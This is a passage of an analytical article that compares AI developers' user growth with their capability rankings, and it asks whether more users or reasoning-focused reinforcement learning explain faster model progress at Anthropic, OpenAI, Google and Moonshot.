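| Developer | Change in users | Change in position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 900 million to 1.2 billion a week, February to December 2026 | Lost the ECI lead in June, shared it in October |
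| Google | 650 million to 1 billion a month, October 2025 to August 2026 | Near the frontier in February, then further behind until October |
| Anthropic | 9 million to 157 million a month on mobile, August 2025 to August 2026 | Took the ECI lead in June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Third to seventh place among Chinese AI apps, August 2024 to June 2025 | Third on the Intelligence Index in July 2026 |

OpenAI and Google both lost ground to competitors for a time while their user numbers were growing. Grok rose after SpaceXAI gained access to Cursor's data, but Grok's base model and SpaceXAI's staff also changed.

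Moonshot lost users after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a ranking of Chinese apps by the tracking site AICPB that Reuters reported that July. Moonshot then released much stronger models, so losing users evidently didn't stop it from improving. If Anthropic's accusation is right, though, Moonshot had Claude's answers to learn from.

Anthropic is the best example in support of the idea that users help improve models. Its mobile audience grew about seventeenfold in a year, and Fable 5 took first place on the ECI with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. But its progress sped up near the beginning of that growth. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites Anthropic's estimate that its capability scores rose by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and by 28.8 points a year from then on.

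Anthropic released Opus 4.5 less than three months after announcing that it would train on consumer chats by default. Some of those chats could have been used in the last stages of the model's training, but there was little time for them to shape the whole model.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic made a similar jump only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI and then got the same benefit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the industry's acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with reasoning models. OpenAI already had a huge number of users by then, but Anthropic made its similar jump a year later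 without needing that many.
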